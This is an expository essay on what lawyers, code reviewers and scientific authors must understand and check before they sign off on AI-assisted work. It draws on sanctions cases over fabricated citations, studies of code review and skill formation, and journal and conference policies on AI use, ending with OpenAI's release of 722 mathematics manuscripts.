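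In *Withers*, a lawyer sued the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over legal fees, and both sides filed invented citations. The city's lead lawyer had used an AI research tool, the plaintiff's had used an AI drafting program, and neither had checked the results. The lead lawyers came from other states, so each side also had a local lawyer, whose signature appeared on the filings.

The city's lead lawyer pointed out that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases were fake. Judge Aycock gave her no credit for this, adopting another judge's description of it as "a stroke of pure luck". The judge also sanctioned the plaintiff's local lawyer, who had discussed the substance of the drafts with her colleague but had not checked the citations. Lawyers had to check that the authorities existed, even if they knew the law or the argument.

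The judge fined the two lead lawyers $3,500 and $2,500 and barred them from her district for two years. She fined the local lawyers $1,000 each and removed them from the case, so both clients had to find new lawyers. The plaintiff's lead lawyer had apologised at a hearing in January, but in March, while still facing possible punishment, she filed unchecked AI-generated papers in another court.

Searching a database of decisions won't reveal invented facts. In 2026 a brief in a New Mexico murder appeal referred to witnesses who did not exist, which a reader could discover only by checking the trial record. AI can also corrupt evidence before a lawyer sees it. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement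 it could write. The Court of Appeal said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. Even if every fact in such a statement were true, the court would be reading words written by AI as if they were the witness's own.

### Why a real case may not support the point

The brief in *Leiske* contained fabricated quotations, which the other side reported to the court. The next day, the lawyer who had signed it filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the statements. One statement cited a real Delaware decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the idea that people who manage a company almost always have a financial stake aligned with it. Vice Chancellor Will read *Perconti* and found that it concerned the use of company money for personal benefit and didn't contain that idea.

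Anyone who looked up *Perconti* would have found it. Hicks works for the Free Law Project, a nonprofit whose free tool can check a citation against more than 18 million others, and she says a match shows only that the case exists. A separate service called a citator can show whether a later court overturned it. Somebody still has to read the case carefully to find out whether it supports the point.

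When reading a decision, the lawyer has to separate what the court decided from what it mentioned in passing or attributed to the losing side. She then has to work out which facts the decision depended on and whether her client's facts are close enough. Suppose her brief cites a decision that a buyer who accepts late deliveries waives the deadline. The decision is real and still stands, and the quotation is exact. But the contract in that case said nothing about waivers, whereas her client's contract allows them only in writing. A lawyer who understands why the buyer lost would see that the brief needs another argument, even though a clerk comparing the quotation with the original would find nothing wrong.

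In an order reproduced by Reason (2026), a judge criticised a lawyer of nearly 40 years' standing who blamed his erroneous citations partly on not normally practising law. The judge wrote that any first-semester law student would know to make sure that an authority supports the point.

Specialised legal research tools reduce hallucinations but don't eliminate them. They retrieve real documents before they answer, so they are less likely to invent a case, but they can still misdescribe one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal tools. Current versions are probably better, but Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a Pennsylvania judge imposed that sanction over eight fake citations from one of the most widely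 used research tools.

Lawyers may also be wrong about what their tools do. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed her AI platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. It did not check them, and nonexistent authorities appeared in eight filings. Even someone who thinks reliable checks can replace understanding would fault her, because she didn't know what had been checked.

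An AI system may eventually judge whether a case supports a point more accurately than most lawyers do. Using one would then probably become part of any reasonable inquiry. It would catch many errors, but the lawyer would still have to exercise the personal judgement that *Pavelic* requires and answer when the judge asked how the facts of the cited case compare with the client's. A brief with perfect citations might still fail to protect the client. Hicks cites tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

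### Signing for other people's work

Few lawyers do all the reading themselves, so courts have to decide how much a signer may leave to colleagues. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the signer in *Leiske* chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool he used. He had left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In November the court fined him $2,500 but did not penalise his firm (Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*).

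Judges agree more about the duty than about the punishment. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware federal case in which a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated conduct rules by filing a brief with AI-generated authorities, but sanctioned only two. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The local lawyers in *Withers* also took responsibility, and still had to pay. The Delaware result seems humane, though a lawyer with too little time to read a brief can usually refuse to sign it or ask for an extension.

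Only authorised people may conduct litigation in England and Wales. In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, the High Court ruled that an unauthorised employee could not do so even under a solicitor's supervision. But the Court of Appeal held, as Datoo explains in the Law Gazette, that an authorised lawyer may delegate the tasks to such an employee if the lawyer keeps responsibility for them and arranges proper direction, supervision and control. It left regulators to work out what that means in practice.

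Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's technology and law committee, thinks the same principle should govern AI. If a system chooses the next procedural step and drafts the document, and a lawyer gives it only a nominal review, he doubts that the lawyer is conducting the litigation. He compares that lawyer to a fuse, whose purpose is to absorb a failure, the role Elish calls a crumple zone. *Mazur* was about a human employee, so it doesn't establish that a lawyer may delegate the same tasks to a machine. But it would be odd if a lawyer needed less control over a machine than over a colleague.

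Datoo asks the solicitors' regulator to explain how lawyers should check AI-generated work, when somebody must sign it off and what records to keep. Vice Chancellor Will's order in *Leiske* gives a good idea of what those records might contain. She required the signer to explain under oath:

- when he used the AI tool, who wrote the prompts and how the output got into the brief;
- what instructions the paralegal received, which tools people used to check the citations, and whether any lawyer verified the text;
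- why he kept the false statements in the corrected version, and whether he had personally read the decisions by then.

The firm had to produce its AI policies and describe its training and safeguards. ComplexDiscovery suggests keeping a similar record of who drafted each section, who verified its citations, and how the firm trained and supervised the drafter. No rule requires such a record yet, but Glickman, an appeal judge, has warned that supervisors may be accountable "if training and oversight have been neglected".

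Some courts want an assurance with the filing itself. UNC Law Library mentions a new state rule that filings must verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Such a certificate reminds lawyers to check, but someone who signs a brief without reading it can sign a certificate the same way. The question whether the signer had read the decisions was more useful, because he had to answer it himself and the judge could follow up. A firm's policy is weaker evidence that a lawyer checked. The city's lead lawyer in *Withers*, a partner, ignored her firm's requirement to check AI output independently.

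### Sorting one paragraph of a motion

David Wang, chief innovation officer at the law firm Cooley, writes that "one can't stand behind a thing one doesn't understand". But Wang, in *AI Tests Lawyers’ Will to Keep Training the Models in Our Minds*, also accepts that a spot check is enough for routine tasks. A single paragraph of a motion usually contains both kinds of work. In this one, from the late supplier's case, the precedent and the quotation are invented for illustration:

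> Under *Harlow v. Pike*, a buyer who repeatedly accepts late deliveries without objecting waives the right to enforce the deadline. The court held that "acceptance without complaint is consent to delay." The plaintiff accepted late deliveries in January and February and did not object (Exhibit C). The defendant does not dispute that the March delivery was also late. It asks the court to enter judgment in its favour on the claim for damages.

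In the table, a check is something another person or a program can do, as long as the lawyer knows that it was done and what it covered. She doesn't need to review work she can delegate entirely.

| Element | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal proposition (acceptance waives the deadline) | Understanding | She certifies under Rule 11(b)(2) that the law supports it, using her own judgement (*Pavelic*) |
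| Citation (*Harlow*) | A check that it exists and remains good law, then understanding of why it supports the point | A real case can be irrelevant (*Leiske*) |
| Quotation | A check against the published decision | Comparing the words settles whether it is accurate |
| Record fact (no objection) | A check against Exhibit C, then comparison with what she knows | Rule 11(b)(3) requires evidence |
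| Concession (the March delivery was late) | Understanding | It takes professional judgement, which the ABA does not let lawyers leave to AI |
| Relief sought (judgment on damages) | Understanding | She answers for its purpose under Rule 11(b)(1), and it has to serve the client's goals |
| Formatting | Delegation | Rule 11(b) certifies nothing about it |

The concession is the easiest of these to overlook because it appears true, cites nothing, and makes the brief sound reasonable. But if the contract defines "delivery" as the date of shipment, the March delivery may have been on time, and the concession gives up the client's best defence. Rule 11 offers him little protection because it exists mainly to protect the court and the other side from baseless claims. He has to rely instead on the lawyer's duty to represent him competently.

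Checking the record fact takes two steps because Exhibit C may be incomplete. A paralegal can confirm that the exhibit contains no objection from the buyer. The lawyer still has to compare the sentence with what her client has told her, much as Centro's directors had to compare the accounts with what they already knew.

Even formatting is safe to delegate only if the program leaves the wording unchanged. Social Science Space notes that the writing assistant Grammarly is among the tools in recorded incidents, and the signer in *Leiske* had used AI to revise the text of a brief. If a program edits a paragraph after the lawyer has approved it, somebody should compare the two versions before she files.

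Reading the relevant parts of sixty decisions at ten minutes each would take ten hours, so the lawyer who signed at five could not have done it herself. The simplest remedy is to cite fewer decisions. An AI system can easily add more, but the lawyer certifies every one she keeps. If fifteen are enough to support the argument, she can read the relevant parts in two and a half hours, and the judge will also have less to read.

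## Code changes: what the approving engineer must know

Unlike a court brief, a code change may stay in use for years while other engineers repair it and build on it. An engineer who reviews a pull request is therefore both looking for defects and learning the code well enough that someone besides the author can explain it and change it safely later.

Both jobs depend on understanding. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main challenge. They also cite a 2014 study of three open-source projects, which found that participation in reviews helped predict how many defects appeared after release.

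### Programs that nobody can explain

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made the classic argument for having people who can explain the code. Programs have to change as people's demands change, so Naur (1985) concluded in *Programming as Theory Building* that programmers should mainly aim to build a theory of how the program solves the problem, and that producing the program is secondary. He borrowed this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. According to *Programming as Theory Building: A Summary*, someone who has a theory can do the work and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

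Suppose an online shop's software waits two seconds before it checks the warehouse's stock. An engineer who has the theory knows that the warehouse needs those two seconds to record the previous sale. Another engineer might delete the delay to make the site faster, and the shop would start selling things it doesn't have.

Naur thought that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It can keep running and producing useful results, but its death becomes apparent when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A new team can revive it only by rebuilding the theory. On this account, a program that AI agents wrote and nobody read has never been alive, at least for its human owners.

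A person still has to decide whether the change is a good idea, even if an AI agent can read the whole program in minutes and reliably make the change itself. The program would then pass Naur's practical test, but the agent still couldn't read a reason that nobody wrote down, such as the one about the warehouse.

Some evidence suggests that teams are losing shared knowledge. In *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI* (2026), developers reported that AI made them faster and more independent but weakened mentoring and the team's shared knowledge. Engineers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that when they work with AI, they read less documentation, step through code with a debugger less, and review less of other people's code. These findings are all self-reported, so records of what reviewers did are worth examining too.

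### Review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues examined the public GitHub projects of 224 organisations that develop AI, where people merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests a quarter. They compared the nine months to June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use. By June 2026, 17% of pull requests contained traces of AI, such as a coding agent's signature. The true share is higher, because many tools leave no traces and some ways of merging code erase them. The typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code as in early 2024.

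A human other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detected AI use, similar to the rate in 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. In June 2026, it was 71%, compared with 79% for the others.

Those figures give the most weight to the projects that merge the most pull requests. When Bodkin and colleagues instead weighted projects by number of core contributors, the gap disappeared, and both rates for June were 78%. Presumably a few projects merge unusually many AI-assisted changes per contributor and review a smaller share of them. In other projects, engineers seem to review AI-assisted code about as often as any other code.

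The results are worse for 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026, when the accounts produced about 15% of everything merged. The decline was smaller among projects that were active throughout the study, where the rate was typically about 40%. The researchers selected these accounts by volume alone and didn't check whether AI wrote the code.

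Reviewers also left fewer comments per line they were supposed to read. In early 2024 they left about four comments per thousand lines of reviewed code. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 1.4 for AI-assisted changes (36% of the earlier level) and 1.8 for other changes (46%).

Much of this apparent collapse in attention comes from the size of the changes. The study's tables imply that the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 lines to 600 without detected AI use and 770 with it. Comments per reviewed pull request fell only from about 1.45 to 1.1 in both groups. A reviewer who leaves one comment on 770 lines has probably read them less closely than one who leaves one comment on 370. But the study also counted files that software generates automatically, which nobody would expect a reviewer to read.

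Comments are only a proxy for attention. An engineer can read a change carefully and write nothing because she finds nothing wrong, or she can leave five remarks about variable names. Comments should also fall if the code is getting better. The count omits reviewers' overall summaries and anything they discussed elsewhere. Bodkin and colleagues accept that such figures can't prove that understanding is poor, and that steady figures wouldn't prove it is good. They propose to examine understanding directly. The comparison between AI-assisted and other changes is even weaker, because the second group contains AI-written code that the researchers couldn't detect.

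### What people learn from code they did not write

Experiments can measure understanding more directly. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half had an AI chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

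In the first pilot study, about a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers switched recruitment platforms and watched screen recordings.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. This is a concern for review because an approver needs to be able to recognise when code is wrong.

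The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant:

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
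| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The two participants who questioned the assistant about its code after it was finished scored highest, and took less than five minutes longer than those who delegated everything. But two people are too few to base a policy on. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also notes that participants chose how to use the assistant, so the curious or capable ones might have scored well regardless.

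The same overview describes a larger experiment, with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, and those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains when they could no longer use it. The two experiments therefore found different average effects of AI, but their results are fairly consistent about which uses help.

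Shen and Tamkin studied people learning something new with a chat assistant. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) is closer to how engineers now work with agents. In that study, 54 computer science students built a small web game, some with an agent that edited the code directly and others with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students who used the agent finished faster and their games worked better, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. Whether a game worked was weak evidence of how well the student understood it.

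The agent's users could review its edits in several ways. Seven students who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for six who let changes through without a separate decision. The file-by-file reviewers also knew more about web programming to begin with, yet they still scored below the average for students who had to write the code themselves. Reviewing code therefore seems to produce some understanding, but less than writing it does, so an approver can't assume that she knows a change as well as a human author would have.

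### What open-source projects ask of contributors

Major open-source projects allow AI-written code but expect a person to answer for it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* has the strictest wording. Contributors must understand their entire submission and be able "to defend everything you submit". If they can't, they shouldn't submit it, and the maintainers who decide what gets in may reject it without a detailed review. Maintainers may also ask for a fuller explanation to check that the contributor knows how the code works.

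The guidelines exempt trivial uses of tools, such as correcting spelling, completing common boilerplate, renaming variables and reformatting. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contributor's right to submit the code. That person must also review all the AI-generated code.

The rule is slightly different at LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers. Contributors must read and review everything an AI system wrote before they ask anyone else to look at it, and they should be able to answer questions during the review. Newcomers should start with changes small enough to understand fully, but the policy doesn't explicitly require full understanding from everyone. It strongly recommends that contributors write the description of a change themselves, and it discourages them from passing a maintainer's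 questions on to a language model.

LLVM's main concern is maintainers' time, so its policy is that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time needed to review it. Checks can help show that worth. One of the policy's examples of a good contribution includes a machine-checked proof, which it calls "a strong signal of value and correctness". Agents may not act in the project's spaces without human approval, except for one bot that maintains certain build files.

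Kernel developers agree more about the need to understand AI-assisted code than about how to disclose AI use. They introduced an "Assisted-by" tag for AI-assisted changes in 2026, but in July Layton (2026) proposed dropping it because people used it inconsistently and nobody was sure what it was for. In another thread that month, a developer suggested that stating the degree of AI use would be more informative, and offered the mock label "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner (2026) replied that each part of the kernel should set its own rule.

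By October, about 10% of changes in the upcoming version carried the tag, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reported that the requirement had been dropped. A day later, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) noted that the proposal had support but had not yet been merged. In the same debate, Linux creator Linus Torvalds argued that developers should understand what they are doing, whichever tools they use. This is a sensible priority, because a tag shows only that AI was involved, and a maintainer can find out whether the contributor understands the code by asking a few questions about it.

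### What AI laboratories do

The companies that build coding agents have moved far from these rules. Selsam barely looks at raw code, and others at OpenAI do the same. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous researcher there, roon, who thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. An Anthropic employee said of days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

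The companies' own descriptions are consistent with these individuals' remarks. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code, said Anthropic was at a stage where automated reviewers check the work and people step in only for exceptions. Anthropic reported that as of August, Claude led 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the results. A person can supervise and approve work in this way without understanding the code.

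The difference is partly reasonable. Kernel maintainers receive code from strangers who may never return to fix it, and they have to maintain it for decades. A laboratory can throw away an experiment after a week, or send a bug back to the agent that caused it. These reasons don't apply to code that the laboratory will depend on for years, or code that restricts what its models can do.

Defenders of the laboratories could argue that no one needs to read the code an AI agent produces, since hardly anyone reads the machine instructions a compiler produces. They could borrow the comparison from Torvalds, who mocked the idea of banning tools by jokingly suggesting that developers should have to give up compilers and write in assembly language to prove that they understand their programs.

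Unlike a compiler, a coding agent makes decisions about what the program should do. A compiler has to preserve the behaviour that the programmer's source code specifies. A request to "retry failed payments" leaves open questions such as what counts as a failure and when to stop retrying. The agent settles these in the code, and the person who made the request may not realise there was anything to decide. People can stop reading code, as they stopped reading machine instructions, only if they can find those decisions somewhere else.

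In open-source projects, the contributor is supposed to understand a change before a maintainer sees it. When an agent writes the change and one engineer approves it, there may be no such contributor, which leaves the approver as the only person who could know what the agent decided.

### An AI-written change to payment retries

Imagine that the online shop loses sales because its connection to the payment provider sometimes fails. A manager asks for automatic retries, and an AI agent produces a 600-line pull request with passing tests. These invented lines, simplified, are at the centre of it:

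```
def charge(order):
    for attempt in range(3):
        key = new_key()
        result = provider.charge(order.total, key)
        if result.ok:
            return result
```

The code tries to charge the customer up to three times and stops when an attempt succeeds. The key is a unique label that should prevent duplicate charges. If the provider receives a key it has seen before, it returns the earlier result instead of charging the customer again.

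Here the protection doesn't work, because the code creates a new key for every attempt. Suppose the provider takes $40 from a customer but its reply gets lost. The shop tries again with a different key, so the provider treats the request as a new purchase and takes another $40.

Moving the third line above the loop fixes this case but not a related one. If the shop's server crashes after the first attempt and restarts, it will run the whole function again and create a new key. So the software has to save the key with the order before the first attempt. That requires a data migration, which here means adding a place for the key to every order in the database.

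The agent's tests might miss all of this. The faulty code would pass a test in which the provider refuses the first request and accepts the second, because the customer pays only once. A test that runs in a second can expose the fault if the simulated provider takes the money and then loses the reply, but someone has to think of that case first.

The approver could divide her attention like this:

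| Part of the change | What she must understand | What tests or tools can settle | What can go unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface with the rest of the shop's software | What a payment request can now return, and how long it can take | Whether all the other code handles every result | Code that never uses payments |
| Duplicate-charge protection | Which attempts count as the same purchase, and where the key is kept | Whether a lost reply or a crash leads to a second charge | Nothing |
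| Failure behaviour | Which failures to retry, and what happens after the last attempt | Whether the code follows those choices | Routine code that records errors |
| Data migration | Whether it is reversible, and what happens to payments in progress | Whether a trial run on a copy keeps every order intact | Individual converted orders |
| Tests | Which failures they simulate, and what counts as a pass | Whether they fail when someone puts the fault back | Most of the set-up code |
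| Boilerplate | That it contains no decisions | Formatting, renaming | Nearly all of it |

Failure behaviour is the easiest of these to underestimate. Retrying an expired card is pointless, but retrying makes sense when the provider doesn't answer. After three unanswered attempts, the shop still doesn't know whether it has been paid. If it tells the customer that the payment failed, she may order again and pay twice, even though every key worked. Somebody has to decide what the shop should tell her, and a test can only confirm that the code carries out that decision.

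That decision also affects the interface, which used to report that a payment had succeeded or failed and now needs a third result, "unknown". If the shipping software sends out every order whose payment hasn't failed, it will start shipping goods that nobody has paid for. An automatic check can list the code that ignores the new result, if the approver knows to ask for one.

The tests need particular care because the agent that wrote them also wrote the code and may have made the same mistake in both. The approver can check by moving the key back inside the loop and rerunning the tests. If they still pass, they don't test for duplicate charges. This check takes a couple of minutes, but she has to know which line matters. Even a machine-checked proof would need someone to define what counts as the same purchase.

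The engineer can leave boilerplate unread for much the same reason that the kernel's guidelines exempt it, but she should check that it is boilerplate. A settings file that looks routine may contain the number of attempts, and a shop that tries 300 times instead of three could overwhelm the provider when it is already in trouble.

Perhaps 60 of the 600 lines need close reading. An engineer who knows the payment system might do that in an hour, but one with 200 changes to approve in a day would not have an hour for each.

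What she learns in that hour will also matter after the change is in use. Suppose that six months later the shop moves to a cheaper provider, which deletes keys after an hour instead of a day. An engineer who understands the protection will see that if the shop's server retries a payment after a two-hour outage, the customer may pay twice. The tests will still pass, because their simulated provider never deletes a key.

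## Scientific papers: what the authors must know

Most scientific papers have several authors, so journals need rules about what each of them answers for. The best-known rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, every author should meet four conditions:

- contributing substantially to the design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data;
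- drafting the paper or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
- giving final approval before publication;
- agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

The committee's last condition requires authors to ensure that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part of the work are "appropriately investigated and ...". They can meet it without understanding every part themselves. Suppose a reader asks a cardiologist why her paper's analysis leaves out 400 patients. She doesn't need to know the answer, but she has to get one, and she can't dismiss the question as a matter for the statistician. She should also be able to say which co-author is responsible for which part, and have confidence in the integrity of her co-authors' contributions.

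This resembles Shulman's rule for teams, that every part of a paper needs an author who understands it. The ICMJE also requires each author to pursue questions about other people's parts. It doesn't directly require authors to understand even their own parts, presumably because people who design a study or analyse its data usually understand what they did.

AI weakens that connection. A researcher could meet all four conditions without understanding the statistics if she thought of the study, had an AI system analyse the data and write the paper, then critically reviewed and approved the draft. She would still have to name herself if someone asked which author was responsible for the statistical model.

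The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The World Association of Medical Editors adds that a chatbot can't give final approval, and that in most jurisdictions an author must be a legal person.

In January 2026, ICMJE added a section called *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* to its recommendations (ICMJE, 2026). The section makes people responsible for reviewing AI-generated content and ensuring it is accurate. ICMJE also asks them to disclose which tool they used and why.

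### Four rules in computing and the sciences

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference, relies mainly on disclosure. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* for the 2027 meeting requires authors to disclose AI help with proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, cleaning data, proving claims or interpreting results. It only recommends disclosing help with drafting text, summarising literature or editing code.

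This division only roughly follows which parts are critical. "Implement methods" is on the required list and "create or edit software code" on the recommended one, although it's hard to do the first without the second. Authors are also responsible for any substantial falsehood that an AI system introduces. The conference suggests that they describe how they checked the system's work, for example by having two authors test the code, but they don't have to follow that template.

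The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the proceedings of many computer science conferences, puts more weight on responsibility. In the TYPES mailing-list discussion of AI-generated submissions, Alcides Fonseca quoted the ACM's rule that authors are "responsible and accountable for any issues relating to the correctness or integrity" of their work, though not necessarily all equally. Fonseca would rather know which author is responsible for which part than which tools they used. Jonathan Aldrich, who has taken part in the ACM's deliberations on violations, said that a student who forgot to mention a harmless use of AI might get only a warning, while someone who used it carelessly and should have known better might get a one-year ban.

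The ACM has since relaxed its disclosure rule. *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right*, a post by a general co-chair of one of its 2027 conferences, explains that authors no longer have to disclose AI help with writing, but must still describe any use of AI in the research itself. The co-chair would drop special disclosure altogether, because readers will soon learn as little from "AI was used" as from "software was used", and wants detailed records of prompts, code changes, failed runs and discarded results instead.

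In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues for mandatory, detailed disclosure after reviewing papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. The conference already had a disclosure rule, but he found it "effectively useless" because it was so vague. Authors who broke it rarely faced any discipline, and only a few of the honest ones gave useful details. His experience is good evidence against vague rules. Dishonest authors could still lie on a more detailed form, but organisers would at least have a false statement to act on.

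NeurIPS (2026), another machine-learning conference, required authors to write most of the text themselves in position papers, which argue for a view. They could use AI in the research behind a paper, but only for copy-editing or similarly peripheral changes to the paper itself. The organisers argued that AI-generated text can depart from what its authors meant, and that reviewers can't tell whether the authors verified every line. Human writing therefore serves as indirect evidence that somebody thought the argument through. This makes sense for an essay, but less for an experiment, because a person can write a whole paper herself without understanding the analysis it reports.

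arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, punishes authors who don't check. FlowingData (2026) reproduces the May 2026 statement by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section. If a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check what a language model produced, he wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper". The authors then face a one-year ban, after which a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will.

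Such evidence includes invented references and leftover remarks from the model, for instance one telling the authors to insert their actual results. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a slightly milder practice to CERN Courier (2026), in which only some authors will need peer review after their suspension, typically for three papers. arXiv usually holds all co-authors jointly responsible if they consented to being listed, but it would not suspend thousands of physicists because one member of their collaboration posted a bad paper.

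An invented reference proves only that nobody looked it up. Dietterich's wider inference is harsh but reasonable, since authors who skipped a one-minute check may well have skipped longer ones. The absence of invented references doesn't show that anyone read the paper, because a program could have removed them. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the penalty but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

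| Rule | Understanding | Checking | Disclosure | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Assumed from each author's contribution | Required for AI-generated content | Required | Each author must help resolve questions about any part |
| ICLR 2027 | Not required | Suggested in a template | Required for central research tasks | Authors answer for all content |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | Human writing stands in for it | Authors who appeal must show it | Required | Authors attest that they followed the rule |
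| ACM | Not required | Left to the authors | Required for research, not writing | All authors, not always equally |
| arXiv | Not required | Penalty for clear evidence of its absence | Not part of the penalty rule | Usually all authors jointly |

None of these rules explicitly requires authors to be able to explain their paper, although the Linux kernel's guidelines require this of people who contribute code.

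### How much unchecked AI work gets into papers

It is easier to measure how much text AI wrote than how much of it the authors checked. NeurIPS used a detector called Pangram to enforce its rule. Pangram divides a paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 75%. It flagged every passage in 28.2% of the 2026 position papers, up from 8.2% in 2025. None of the 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed, scored as high as 50%.

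A few AI-written sentences could make the detector flag a long passage, so the organisers repeated the test with passages of about 100 words. The share of papers with at least 90% of passages flagged fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The organisers rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions. In 22 of those, the detector had flagged at least half of the paper, although the authors had denied using AI or made no declaration. For another 123 papers, the organisers asked the authors for evidence of their own work.

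These figures don't measure whether the authors had checked the text. Disclosure rates are even less informative. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reports that only 3.3% to 5.7% of authors submitting to two groups of medical journals disclosed using AI, which probably undercounts actual use.

Kretschmer judged at least 12 of the 42 papers he handled for SODA to be low-quality and AI-heavy, and half of those were obvious. One of the others got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but hadn't noticed that the later proofs had no substance. One paper's authors admitted that they had never read it and were testing whether it could get past human reviewers. The count is one reviewer's judgement of one set of papers, but the admission shows that some authors submit work they haven't read.

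Invented references also appear in papers by established researchers. GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, alerted Kyunghyun Cho, a professor at New York University, to incorrect citations in a NeurIPS 2025 paper he co-wrote. He and a co-author checked them, publicly explained what had happened and notified the organisers. They had missed the errors before publication, but their response met the ICMJE's requirement that authors investigate and resolve questions about their work.

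None of the figures above measures the rate of invented references. To estimate it, researchers would have to look up every reference in a random sample of papers and confirm by hand that any missing from databases don't exist, since databases have gaps. They would also need a sample from before ChatGPT for comparison, because people were already garbling citations then.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

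On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all from an internal model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A mathematician who read one manuscript a day would need almost two years to finish them, and one is 199 pages long.

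*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%. OpenAI warned that some of the other results might have problems and promised to fix them quickly.

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them the next day. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Such an error can be a single wrong character. For example, an argument might require two quantities to cancel, as in x − x = 0. If the second quantity should have been added, the total is 2x and the argument fails.

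OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports that the changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions. Leech and colleagues consider repairs like these normal in advanced mathematics. The withdrawals and revisions affected only 2.4% of the manuscripts, but that figure includes just the problems found almost immediately.

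OpenAI answered for the errors through a spokesperson, who said the company welcomed scrutiny and would correct papers or, if it couldn't, withdraw them. It published an explanation of each flaw and promised to keep earlier versions public. This is a real form of accountability, but a promise to correct a proof doesn't help a mathematician who wants to know why its main idea should work, and the company published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

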